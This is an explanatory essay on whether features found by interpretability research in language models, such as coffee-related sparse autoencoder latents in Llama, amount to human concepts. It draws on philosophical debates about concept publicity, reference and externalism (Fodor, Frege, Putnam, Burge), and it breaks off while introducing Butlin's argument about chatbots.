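# Are neural network features human concepts, or only approximations of them?

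## What features and concepts are, and what it would mean for them to match

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their makers do not know beforehand what the numbers inside them stand for. Researchers in a field called interpretability study those numbers. They have picked out many recurring patterns in the activity of networks, which they call features, and labeled them with ordinary words such as "coffee" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Philosophers have long argued about concepts, the building blocks of thought, and about whether two people ever have exactly the same one. A label like "coffee" connects the two subjects because it is also the name of a concept that people have.

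Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature of this kind in Llama 3.1, a language model that anyone can download and inspect. Another language model had labelled the feature "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage about a café, and did the same in German and Japanese versions of the passage. It did not activate on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". When the researchers increased the feature's strength and let the model continue the words "My favorite drink is", the answer changed from a margarita to coffee.

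The label could mean that the network has the same concept of coffee that a person has, or only that something in the network behaves enough like that concept for the word to be useful. The missed words don't settle which reading is right, since many people who have the concept of coffee couldn't say what a ristretto is. The success in three languages doesn't settle it either, because a good imitation might also manage that. To choose between the readings, we need to know what it would take for a feature to match a concept.

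### From numbers to features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up numbers from the layer before it, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. A language model splits its input into words and pieces of words, and at every layer it produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each one. In the version of Llama that Ronge and colleagues used, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Just as two numbers give the position of a point on a sheet of paper, these 4,096 numbers give the position of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the network's activation space, where the same geometry applies.

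A direction in that space specifies fixed proportions for changing the numbers, such as raising one a little and lowering another a lot. How far an activation vector extends along a direction measures how strongly that direction is present. Directions became interesting because some of them correspond to meanings. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, recalls a famous early case from 2013 in Word2vec, a small network that represents each word by one vector. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt" show the same pattern, so the space seems to have a direction for gender.

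A feature is, roughly, a variable that researchers take a network to represent in its activity, often as a direction. But researchers use the term loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things called features: single units, directions, the entries that a sparse autoencoder learns, and the nodes of a circuit (a part of the network that accounts for some behaviour). Researchers now favour single units less because many respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and one unit takes part in many features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis, since mixed responses can also arise without it.

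Probes and sparse autoencoders are the two tools for finding features that will matter most here. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a labelled property off activation vectors. For example, they might label the subject of each sentence as singular or plural and test whether the probe can recover the labels from the vectors alone. A probe therefore starts from a category that somebody already has, while a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activation vectors from a few active units out of a very large set (32,768 for each layer in the coffee case). Each unit is called a latent, and a person or another model labels it afterwards by looking at the texts on which it was active. Each latent also has a direction in the original model's activation space, so researchers can push the model's activity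 along it and observe the output, which is called steering. In the best-known demonstration, as Grindrod recounts, researchers at Anthropic steered Claude along a Golden Gate Bridge feature until it talked only about the bridge and described itself as the bridge.

The definition of "feature" affects whether it is an open question that features match human concepts. Barez and colleagues use the word for representations that correspond to a concept humans can interpret, and they require a feature's activity to both predict the concept's presence and affect its expression. Under this definition, a representation must match a human concept in some way to count as a feature. Ronge and colleagues use "feature" for any latent, whatever it turns out to do, so finding out whether a given feature matches anything requires an experiment.

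### Vehicle and content, token and type

A second ambiguity in the word "feature" causes more trouble. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means a direction inside the model and sometimes the thing in the world, such as a bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. On a paper map, the vehicle is a blue line and the content is a river. In a network, the vehicle may be a direction or something more abstract. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up Nicholas Shea's suggestion that a vehicle can be a whole set of points in a network's state space. This is convenient because the word "coffee" produces different activation vectors in different sentences.

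The claim that a network has the human concept of coffee must mean that something in the network has the same content as the human concept, or plays the same role. It can't mean that the two take the same form, because a brain has cells and a language model has lists of numbers.

It is easy to misidentify what a latent represents. In layer 29 of Llama, Ronge and colleagues found another latent with a coffee label, "references to coffee". It was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The latent's effect on the output fits the inputs that activate it, but it seems to represent a string of letters rather than the drink.

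The other distinction is between a single occurrence, or token, and its kind, or type. (Engineers use "token" differently, for the word pieces a language model processes.) If two people each say "coffee", they make two utterances of one word. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, use the distinction to answer the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that ideas are private and that no one can have somebody else's. They reply that this is true of tokens but doesn't prevent people from sharing concepts. Two people share a concept when each has a token of the same type, just as two people can utter the same sentence.

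The same answer is available for networks. The activity of the coffee latent at one point in one text is a token, and the hard part is deciding whether it belongs to the same type as a token in somebody's head. That depends on how we sort tokens into types. People and machines can share types if we sort by content or by function, but not if we sort by physical make-up. Sorting by content may also give a different result from sorting by function.

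### Content, cognitive significance and conception

A concept is a constituent of thought that applies to some things and not to others. Concept names are conventionally written in capitals, as in DOG, DEBT and COFFEE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes three views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them), or abstract meanings that a thinker grasps. The first view is the default in cognitive science and applies most directly to networks. Someone who holds the second view can instead ask whether a network can tell coffee from tea and draw the right inferences about coffee.

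Two concepts can agree in some respects and differ in others. Frege's example was the morning star and the evening star, which are both the planet Venus. The two concepts have the same referential content because they refer to the same thing, but they differ in cognitive significance because they present it in different ways. People had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, but not that the morning star is the morning star. GEORGE ORWELL and ERIC BLAIR differ in the same way for a reader who does not know that "Orwell" was a pen name.

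A conception is the body of beliefs, examples and images that a thinker connects with a concept. A Leibniz scholar knows a great deal about Leibniz, while a novice may know only that he was a philosopher. Their conceptions have little in common, but both are thinking about the same man, and the novice can follow when the scholar talks about him. So even a very large difference in conception doesn't prove a difference in concept.

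The text from which a language model learns contains more about coffee than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a model that learns from text alone has never tasted any. Whatever conception of coffee it has must differ from a drinker's. That difference does not show that the model lacks the concept, because people who share a concept also differ in what they know, but it does not show that the model has the concept either.

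### Four things a match can mean

In the simplest kind of match, a feature is active in exactly the cases where the concept applies. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, so mismatch can be measured by how much that set differs from the set of inputs that activate the feature. An approximate match has some false alarms and some misses, such as a coffee feature that is inactive on "ristretto". Because activity comes in degrees, researchers also have to choose how strong it must be for the feature to count as active.

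A good score also depends on which cases are chosen. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) imagines a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. Something that responds to orange and something that responds to basketballs would agree perfectly on those pictures, even though they track different things, a colour and a kind of ball.

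A feature and a concept match in reference when they are about the same thing. They can match in reference without matching in application, because representations can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog whose nervous system responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the frog's inner state represented whatever triggers it, its content would be FLY-OR-BEE, and the frog could never make a mistake. Many philosophers therefore appeal to function. On their view, the state refers to what it is supposed to respond to, given the evolution or training that shaped it, so responding to the bee is an error. By the same reasoning, a latent could refer to coffee and misfire on "coffin". That explanation is less likely for the layer 29 latent, given what happened when the researchers suppressed it, but they could not have learned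 this from a list of the words that activate it.

A feature and a concept match exactly in reference if they refer to the same thing, such as the same bridge or the same kind of drink. Approximate matches are harder to define. A feature for hot drinks is close to COFFEE in a fairly clear sense, because most of what one covers the other covers too. Single objects don't overlap in this way, so a feature for the bridge next to the Golden Gate Bridge just refers to a different bridge. Reference also can't distinguish between concepts of things that don't exist. Margolis and Laurence, in *Concepts*, mention unicorns and phlogiston (a substance that chemists once believed to escape from burning things) among the things people can think about. UNICORN and PHLOGISTON are plainly different concepts, even though neither refers to anything.

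A representation's functional role is what it does in its system, including the inferences it supports and the outputs it affects. A feature would match a concept's role exactly if it did everything in the network's processing that the concept does in a person's thinking, and approximately if it did only part of this. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes with negative ones, and so has learned addition to a degree. He says that part of a model represents a concept only if it meets conditions on both application and role. The part must be active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must change how the concept affects the model's predictions. He adds that models usually meet such conditions only approximately.

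Whether a model can match a human concept exactly depends partly on what the concept's role includes. Millière and Buckner note that the philosopher Ned Block's account of meaning as conceptual role included links from the senses and to behaviour. A text-only model has neither in any straightforward way, so if those links are part of the role of COFFEE, the model cannot match it exactly, however well it reasons about caffeine. If the role includes only inferences between thoughts, whether the model can match it remains an open question.

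The remaining kind of match concerns relations to other concepts. COFFEE is close to TEA, further from SOUP and very far from TAXATION, and a network's representations might keep the same pattern. According to Grindrod, people who work with word vectors treat two spaces as capturing a word's meaning alike to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. The spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and the word's position in itself does not matter. An exact match would reproduce all the neighbours and, on a stricter standard, all the relative distances too. Anything less is approximate, and the share of neighbours in common measures how close the match is. Unlike a match in functional role, this kind can be measured without knowing whether the system uses these relations.

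A latent in layer 18 of Llama shows how a feature can match a concept in application but not in role. Its label was "references to pigeons and airborne topics", and Ronge and colleagues found that it was active on the words "Racing Pigeon". They then gave the model the opening "An example for a bird is". Without steering, the model answered "hummingbird". When they steered it with the latent, it answered "American Robin" at three different strengths. So the latent agrees with PIGEON in application, at least on that phrase, but doesn't affect the output as PIGEON should. A robin is still a bird, so the result is not far off in terms of neighbouring concepts. The test used one prompt, and the label was odd to begin with. Perhaps the latent represents something broader than pigeons and the label is wrong, which checking its application alone would not have suggested.

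### Which match would make them the same concept

An approximate match of any of these kinds supports the resemblance reading. To be identical to a human concept, a feature must match it exactly, and the main theories of concepts disagree about what has to match.

In the classical theory, a concept is built from simpler ones that define it, as BACHELOR is from UNMARRIED and MAN. Two thinkers share a concept when they define it the same way, and so apply it under the same conditions. In prototype theories, and related theories based on remembered examples, whether something counts as a spoon depends on how close it is to typical cases, such as a metal or wooden spoon, so similarity relations matter most. In what psychologists call theory theories, a concept is identified by its place in a body of explanatory knowledge, such as the knowledge that a virus causes the runny nose in flu. This is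 closest to identifying concepts by their functional role. Atomists hold that no inner structure makes a concept like COFFEE the concept it is, and they usually identify it by its connection with coffee itself, that is, by its reference.

Some positions combine these. Rey (1998), in *Concepts*, describes two-factor theories, which give a concept an internal component for the purposes of psychology and an external one that determines what it applies to. Laurence and Margolis propose that concepts are atoms with several kinds of structure attached. On a view like theirs, a network could in principle have the same atom as a person even if the prototypes and beliefs attached to it were only roughly like the person's.

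## The argument that concepts must be shared exactly

The claim that a network has the human concept of coffee assumes that people all have the same concept of coffee. Philosophers use the term "publicity" for the view that different thinkers can have exactly the same concept. If publicity is false, your concept of coffee only resembles your neighbour's, and a network whose feature resembled both would share the concept in the same sense that you and your neighbour do. It therefore matters how good the reasons are for thinking that people share concepts exactly.

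The idea goes back to Frege. *Thinking Alike* (Valente 2020) starts from a footnote in Frege's 1892 essay on sense and reference, where he wrote that by a "thought" he meant the objective content of thinking, which several thinkers can share, and not the act of thinking itself. Frege concluded that thoughts are not in anybody's mind. A century later, the philosopher Jerry Fodor kept the claim that people share thoughts but rejected that conclusion. In *Concepts* (1998), he held that concepts are symbols in the head, and that two people share one when they have tokens of the same type.

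Fodor set five conditions on any theory of concepts, which Stainton and Viger (2000) list in a review of his book. Concepts must be particular things in the mind, things must fall under them, they must combine into thoughts, people must learn quite a lot of them, and they must be public. Fodor admitted that he could be wrong about these conditions, but he thought nobody could drop one without also dropping the theory that thinking consists of operations on mental representations.

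He thought that very different people could share a concept. In his examples, he and Aristotle both had FOOD, he and Einstein both had TRIANGLE, and he and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, both had TREE. He argued that if a theory or an experiment implies that his concept differs from theirs, there is strong reason to doubt that it is right about concepts.

### Fodor's argument from psychological laws

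We predict what people will do from what they believe and want. Someone who is thirsty and believes that there is water in the kitchen will usually go to the kitchen. Fodor's main argument starts from predictions like this one:

1. Psychology explains what people do by laws about people who believe or want the same things, such as "Thirsty people seek water".
2. A law of this kind covers many people only if their beliefs and desires have the same content.
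3. Beliefs and desires consist of concepts, so people whose beliefs and desires have the same content have the same concepts.
4. Therefore, different people can have the same concepts.

*Are Concepts Public?* (Lalumera, 2005) quotes a passage in which Fodor supported this by asking what would follow if it were false. Suppose everybody else's concept WATER differs from Fodor's. Then only Fodor has ever wanted a drink of water, and the law about thirsty people covers only him. Nobody else can state the law, because other people express a different concept when they say "water".

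### What "public" can mean

How much the argument proves depends on what counts as sharing a concept. Lalumera identifies three standards for calling a concept "public". The strongest requires the same referent and the same cognitive significance. A weaker one requires the same referent but only similar cognitive significance, so each of us has our own concept of ducks, and what we know about ducks partly overlaps. The weakest requires only the same referent. By that standard, two people share EIFFEL TOWER if each has some way of keeping track of the tower and thinking about it, even if their ways differ.

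Only the strongest standard requires the concepts themselves to be identical, while the weakest requires just that they refer to the same thing.

It isn't obvious which standard Fodor had in mind. Lalumera reads him as demanding the strongest one and complains that he never gives a convincing argument for it. In *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, Aydede (1998) suspects that Fodor wrote "concept" where he meant "content" when discussing publicity. For Fodor, content is just reference, so on this reading he required only shared referents.

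### Do the premises hold?

Philosophers disagree about the premise that psychology has laws about belief and desire. Some expect neuroscience to replace explanations based on beliefs and desires, and others accept these explanations but deny that they involve laws. Fodor dismissed both groups rather quickly, but a weaker premise would serve him nearly as well. *The Myth of Concept Publicity* (Duhau Girola, 2012) gives the example of people who go to a sandwich shop because they are hungry and believe they will find sandwiches there. This generalisation has many exceptions, such as hungry people who are on a diet, but it explains the behaviour of many different people, and publicity would account for that success.

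The premise that people must have the same content is harder to defend in the form that Fodor needs. Duhau Girola points out that many generalisations hold across people just because they live in the same environment and so have concepts with the same referents. A chemist who thinks of water as H2O and a child who knows only that it comes out of taps will both go to the tap when thirsty. Duhau Girola holds that similar concepts are enough where shared referents aren't. Andy Clark and Jesse Prinz, whom Lalumera quotes, say much the same about people who visit a chiropractor when their backs hurt. Fodor even granted that, for all he knew, every powerful law of psychology might be about people with similar beliefs. But he argued that nobody can explain what makes two beliefs similar without relying on something identical, which is a separate argument with its own replies.

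On Fodor's own theory, people can share contents without sharing concepts. If content is just reference, then WATER and H2O have the same content. Fodor accepted this but held that they are different concepts, since a person can have one without the other. He located the difference in the mental symbol, or vehicle. Aydede therefore writes a Fodorian concept as a pair. DOG, for example, consists of what it refers to (dogs) and a mental symbol, #dog#. Fodor thought psychological laws are stated only in terms of contents, so the same law can apply to two people who refer to the same things with different symbols, and who by his definition have different concepts. Given these views, the truth of the laws is no reason to believe that people share concepts.

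Fodor might reply that people share the symbols as well, but Aydede argues that Fodor cannot say when symbols in two heads belong to the same type. If we sort them by reference, WATER and H2O count as one concept again. If we sort them by physical make-up, hardly any two people will have the same symbols, because brains differ. That leaves functional role, which Fodor seems to have chosen. Yet he had argued for years, against rival theories, that no two people's symbols have the same functional role. If he was right about that, concepts as he defines them don't meet his own requirement that people share them.

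Fodor could still fall back on the claim that people share only contents. Aydede's objection uses the example of Superman, whose other identity is the reporter Clark Kent. People in danger feel safer when they believe that Superman is nearby, but not when they believe that Clark Kent is nearby, although both names refer to the same person. A psychology whose laws mention only reference cannot distinguish the true generalisation from the false one. Fodor treated cases like this as exceptions to the laws, but then it is puzzling that ordinary people generalise about them so easily.

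The argument from laws therefore gives good support to the claim that people share referents. The Superman case suggests that they also share something finer-grained than referents, though not necessarily identical concepts. A defender of publicity could instead argue that identical concepts best explain how well we predict one another. They would then need a further reason to prefer this to the explanation that people's concepts are merely similar, because successful prediction alone doesn't favour either.

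### Communication, disagreement and reports of belief

Another argument for publicity comes from communication. When you understand what someone tells you, it is natural to say that you grasp the same thought the speaker expressed. Onofri (2017), in *The Publicity of Thought*, takes this as the main support for publicity and adds that, similarly, someone who remembers on Friday what she learned on Monday has the same belief on both days.

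Valente recommends asking whether two people would understand each other, because we are surer about this than about whether they "think the same". A computer specialist and a layperson who knows only that megabytes measure the size of programs may both accept that a floppy disk can store 1.44 megabytes. It is hard to say whether they are thinking the same thing, but if the specialist said this to the layperson, the layperson would presumably understand. If understanding requires a shared thought, they share the concept MEGABYTE even though the specialist knows far more.

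Lalumera denies that communication requires exactly shared concepts. On her view, a shared referent is enough for communication to start, and years of talking then make people's concepts more alike. This seems right about how children learn words like "mortgage", but a case from the philosopher Brian Loar, which Onofri discusses, shows that a shared referent is not always enough. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. The same man is now on television, but neither recognises him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television. Jones thinks he means the man on the train, and so misunderstands Smith despite having the right man in mind.

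The philosopher Richard Heck describes a case that counts against the strongest standard. Two people look at a bottle from different sides. One says "That bottle is half-empty", and the other understands, even though the bottle looks different to them. Heck concludes that people can communicate without having the same thought. Together, the two cases suggest that communication requires more than a shared referent but doesn't require the referent to appear the same way to both people.

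The argument from disagreement comes from Frege. In a passage quoted in *Frege on sense and reference*, he argues that if every thought belonged to only one person, each person would have a private science, and no two of these sciences could contradict each other. He compares this to two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. Misenheimer, in *The Publicity of Concepts*, applies the point to everyday cases. Two people who seem to disagree about the colour of a garment may really disagree, or they may be talking past each other. If people hardly ever shared a thought, nearly all disagreement would be merely apparent, and the distinction would no longer be useful.

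But the two people in Frege's example are talking about different banknotes, so the example shows only that people who disagree must be talking about the same thing, and not that they must think of it in the same way. If one astronomer says that the morning star has a moon and another says that the evening star has none, they can't both be right, even though their concepts differ in cognitive significance. So disagreement, like the law about thirsty people, gives us a reason to believe that people share referents, but little reason to believe that they share exactly the same concepts.

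People also use their own concepts when they report one another's beliefs. In the best-known example, from Tyler Burge, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his ankles and also in his thigh. His doctor knows that he can't have it in his thigh, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. We still say that patient and doctor share the belief that the patient has arthritis in his ankles. If the patient's mistake had given him a different concept, this report would apparently be false.

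Loar answered with a variation that Onofri recounts. Paul understands the English word "arthritis" well. While living in France, he learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it is French for "arthritis", and comes to think that one can have "arthrite" in the thigh. He then decides that he has both ailments in his ankles. He now has two beliefs, and the English sentence "Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" reports either of them correctly. So the fact that one report fits both the doctor and the patient doesn't prove that they believe exactly the same thing.

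### The trouble with building beliefs into concepts

Publicity is hard to reconcile with most psychological theories of concepts, on which concepts consist of prototypes, remembered examples or explanatory knowledge. As Lalumera explains, what you know about dogs depends on which dogs you have met and what you have read about them, so your concept DOG and mine are bound to differ.

The problem is worst for holism, the view that two thoughts are the same only if all their inferential connections are the same. Onofri's example is the thought that Hesperus (the evening star) is bright. Most of us connect this thought with beliefs about other heavenly bodies and the Solar System, so for a holist, anyone who disagrees with us about any of these has a different thought. Duhau Girola adds that a person's connections change with every new piece of information, so on a holistic view you would lose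 your old concept of coffee on learning that coffee plants are related to gardenias.

An obvious repair is to say that only a few beliefs determine a concept. For BACHELOR, one might be the belief that bachelors are unmarried. People could then disagree about everything else and still share the concept. But this requires a principled way of choosing those beliefs, and Fodor, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, thought there was none. For example, the belief that coffee contains caffeine can't be part of the concept COFFEE if people who drink decaffeinated coffee also have that concept. The belief that coffee comes from roasted seeds doesn't seem necessary either, since a child who thought it came from bark could still ask whether there was any coffee left.

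Fodor's solution was to leave beliefs out and say that a symbol means coffee because of its causal connection with coffee. Misenheimer thinks this fails, as does any theory that treats having a concept as something only individuals do, including Christopher Peacocke's. Subtle differences between individuals would affect which concepts they have, so at most they would have very similar concepts, and Misenheimer argues that similarity is not enough. Misenheimer's alternative is a social theory that ties concepts closely to words in a public language, so that people share MORTGAGE in much the way they share the word "mortgage".

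This verdict agrees with Aydede's, and it fits Fodor's concepts if they include the mental symbol. It seems too strong if sharing a referent is enough to share a concept. Two individuals with very different histories can both have some causal connection to the same drink, and we can say so without a social theory.

### The conflict with Frege's constraint

Under a second principle of Frege's, now known as Frege's constraint, two thoughts are different if a person can rationally accept one and reject the other at the same time. An astronomer who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus (the morning star) can believe that Hesperus is bright and deny that Phosphorus is, so these are two thoughts, even though both are about Venus. Frege's constraint therefore gives us a reason to count small differences between thoughts, even though publicity gives us a reason to ignore them.

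Duhau Girola shows how hard it is to find a standard for when concepts are the same that meets both Frege's constraint and publicity. In one example, Bob thinks that there were two people called Albert Einstein, and all he believes about either is that he was a famous German physicist of the twentieth century. Bob isn't irrational, so he must have two concepts, but he connects both with the same name and description. Descriptions are thus too coarse to satisfy Frege's constraint. They are also too fine for publicity, because two people rarely connect exactly the same description with a name. Duhau Girola concludes that we should give up publicity, because we can't make sense of Bob without two concepts but may be able to explain communication with concepts that are only similar.

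In *Two Constraints on a Theory of Concepts*, Onofri (2016) had also found the two principles inconsistent, but in *The Publicity of Thought* Onofri tries to reconcile them. Heck's example of a bottle illustrates both the problem and the proposed solution. Rose says that the bottle is half-empty, and Al, who sees it from another side, agrees. Al also looks at the bottle from Rose's position, but he doesn't realise it is the same one and judges that it is not half-empty. By Frege's constraint, Al is thinking of the bottle in two different ways. The way he thinks of it from Rose's position seems to be the way she thinks of it. If so, the thought he had when he agreed with her was different from hers, even though they understood each other.

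Onofri answers that thoughts are the same if they are linked, which means roughly that their thinkers know them to be about the same thing. Standing in the same place does not make two thoughts the same. Rose and Al were attending to the bottle together, so each knew which bottle the other meant, and their thoughts were linked. The thought Al has from Rose's position is not linked with either of these, because he takes it to be about another bottle. Al therefore shares a thought with Rose and also has two thoughts of his own, as the two principles require. The proposal also explains what went wrong between Smith and Jones, who were thinking of the same man but didn't know it.

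Treating linked thoughts as the same thought raises a technical problem. Ann's thought may be linked with Ben's, and Ben's with Cara's, while Ann's isn't linked with Cara's because the two know nothing of each other. But if Ann's thought is the same as Ben's, and Ben's is the same as Cara's, then Ann's must be the same as Cara's. Onofri therefore counts thoughts as the same whenever a chain of links connects them. *Shareability of Thought and Frege's Constraint*, a reply to Onofri, argues that this proposal still violates Frege's constraint and suggests a modification.

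A chain of linked thoughts could cause a violation. Suppose Paul tells a bilingual doctor in French that he has "arthrite" in his ankles, and a week later tells her in English that he has "arthritis" there. The doctor knows that the words mean the same, so on Onofri's account she has a single thought. Each of Paul's two thoughts is linked to hers, and the chain makes his two thoughts one. Yet Paul could rationally accept one and reject the other.

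Valente is also sceptical of such accounts, arguing that relations between thoughts are neither sufficient nor necessary for publicity. Valente finds that publicity conflicts with several other plausible principles, including that people with the same thought should behave the same way, and concludes that "Publicity must go". But Valente does not welcome this conclusion. Frege's constraint only distinguishes thoughts that one person has at one time, so without publicity we would need another account of what it is for two thinkers to think alike. We need such an account to compare a person with a network.

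The weakest form of publicity, which requires only that people's concepts refer to the same thing, is consistent with all this. The astronomer's two concepts both refer to Venus, and other people's concepts can too. The conflict arises only for those who say people also share a concept's cognitive significance.

### What publicity would demand of a network

Fodor's argument starts from the success of laws about people, so it extends to networks only if those laws also predict what networks do. Some of the laws can't apply to a model that only processes text. For example, people who want coffee and believe that a café sells it tend to go there, but such a model can't go anywhere. Other laws could apply to it. People who believe that a drink is ordinary coffee, and that ordinary coffee contains caffeine, will usually expect the drink to contain caffeine, and researchers can check whether a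 model draws the same conclusion.

Publicity also limits what counts as evidence against a network. If two people can share COFFEE despite some difference between them, the same difference between a person and a network can't by itself show that the network lacks it. Skill at sorting may not settle the question either way. Fodor (2004) argued that which concepts you have depends on what you can think about, not on what you know or know how to do. If that is right, the accuracy of a latent that was active on every mention of coffee and on nothing else would still not show that the network had COFFEE.

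The weakest standard requires something in the network to refer to coffee itself, not to the word "coffee" or the letters "coff". If concepts are the parts of thoughts, it must also make the same contribution to many different thoughts, such as that coffee is expensive or that nobody ordered any. The favourite-drink test by Ronge and colleagues used only one sentence opening, so it covered a small part of what the concept does for a person.

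The strongest standard also requires the network to think of coffee in the same way as people do. It is doubtful that people meet this standard with one another, so a network that fails it may be no different from a person in that respect. On Onofri's account, the network and the person talking to it would both have to know that they were thinking about the same drink. This assumes that a network can know things. Researchers also could not establish such shared knowledge by examining a latent on its own, because linking is a relation between the thoughts of two thinkers.

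## Sharing a concept by referring to the same thing

People with very different beliefs can share a concept if something other than their beliefs determines which concept it is. The usual candidate is what the concept refers to. A coffee grower and a small child would then both have the concept COFFEE because each has a concept that refers to coffee, however little the child knows about it. Philosophers have proposed that causes, communities or functions determine what a concept refers to.

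### Fodor's atomism

Fodor called his theory informational atomism. *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* defines atomism as the thesis that a concept's relations to other concepts do not help make it the concept it is. Someone could therefore have the concept COW without the concept HERBIVORE. A person who never inferred that a watch has a battery, or who drew very odd conclusions about watches, could still have WATCH.

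The "informational" part concerns where content comes from. Fodor held that a concept refers to a property because a law connects the two, so that instances of the property cause the concept to occur in thought, or would in the right circumstances. The causal route can vary. Seeing coffee, smelling it and reading the label on a jar can all make someone think of coffee, and beliefs may help, such as the belief that labels are usually accurate. None of these beliefs is part of the concept, because another route would have connected it with the same property.

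Things that a concept doesn't refer to can also cause it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain Fodor's answer to this problem with the example of a mule painted to look like a zebra. The mule may make people think ZEBRA, but only because zebras do. Zebras would still have this effect if no mule ever fooled anybody. So the concept refers to zebras, and applying it to the mule is a mistake.

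*Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* defends a rival view, localism, on which only some of a concept's relations matter. Fodor had asked for a principled way of choosing the relations that matter. Localists include whatever the best psychological models include, such as a few typical features of cats and the causal links between them. Fodor also objected that prototypes don't combine as concepts should. For example, the typical pet fish lives in a bowl, but the typical pet doesn't, and neither does the typical fish. Localists reply that it is enough if such structures can combine properly, even if they often pick up extra features. Even if that reply works, localism doesn't guarantee that people share concepts, because your model of cats and mine may contain different features, a problem atomism avoids.

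In *Coping with informational atomism*, Jacob (2020) objects that this view deprives content of its expected causal role. If the content of COFFEE consists in a law that connects the concept with something outside the head, it isn't obvious how that content affects anything inside it. Brook (2007) raises a similar difficulty in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. Computation depends on the internal properties of symbols, and no internal property guarantees a relation to something external.

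### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued that a speaker's mental state doesn't determine what their words refer to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and seas contain a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam supposed that a typical speaker on Earth and one on Twin Earth had exactly the same thoughts and feelings at that time. He held that "water" nevertheless referred to H2O when the speaker on Earth used it and to XYZ when the speaker on Twin Earth did.

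His reason is that people introduce such words by pointing at examples. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the liquid in the glass and anything that is the same liquid. What counts as the same liquid depends on facts that chemists may need decades to discover. An English speaker who called a sample of XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have corrected him.

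For other words, experts already exist. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same (by "concept" he meant something closer to a conception). His word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his linguistic community could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, people who buy gold rings rely on others to test the metal.

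In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) extended the argument from words to thoughts, using the patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge imagines that the patient has the same body and experiences, and speaks and hears the same words, but lives in a community where "arthritis" also covers various ailments outside the joints. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word that does, so Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says there that he has "arthritis" in his thigh, he expresses a different belief, which may well be true.

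Putnam summed up his view by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading. On Burge's view, meanings are in the head, but which meanings they are depends partly on things outside it.

Not all philosophers are externalists, although the New Statesman (2025) quotes one, Sawyer, as saying "We're all externalists now." Some think that the patient could have his own concept, which covers thighs as well as joints, so that what he told his doctor was true. His behaviour counts against this. When the doctor corrected him, he gave up his belief and asked what else might be wrong with his thigh, which would have been strange if he had meant something different by the word.

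### Groundhogs and woodchucks

Concepts with the same referent, such as those of the morning star and the evening star, can differ in cognitive significance. So can concepts of kinds. *Lessons in Mentalese* (1998), a Times Higher Education review of Fodor's book, describes Lois Lane as believing that Superman adores groundhogs and that Clark Kent loathes woodchucks, although groundhogs are woodchucks. Fodor distinguished such concepts by their mental symbols, but Molder (1999), in *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts*, argues that Fodor's account still leaves out their cognitive significance.

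The philosopher Simon Prosser argues that people who share a concept by sharing a word also share its cognitive significance. If someone tells you that beech trees are native to Britain, you can conclude that beeches have grown there for thousands of years without first working out what the speaker means by "beech trees". The misunderstanding between Smith and Jones about the man on the train involved the word "he", which a hearer has to interpret. On Prosser's account, Lois could share GROUNDHOG with people who say "groundhog" and WOODCHUCK with people who say "woodchuck". Bob is a harder case for this account because he thinks there were two people called Albert Einstein and so has two concepts for one name, which suggests that sharing a word makes a match in cognitive significance likely but doesn't guarantee it.

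### Butlin's argument about chatbots

The philosopher Patrick Butlin applied these ideas to machines in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). His main example was a chatbot, then hypothetical, that would ask people about their symptoms and recommend what to do.

Butlin starts from the claim that representation depends on function. The function of the sentence "My skin is red" is to convey information about the speaker's skin. It can do this only if the skin is red, so it is true in that case and false otherwise. The parts of a machine get their functions from what the whole machine is for. Butlin therefore works out what a machine's internal states could represent by asking what the machine is supposed to do and what information it would need.

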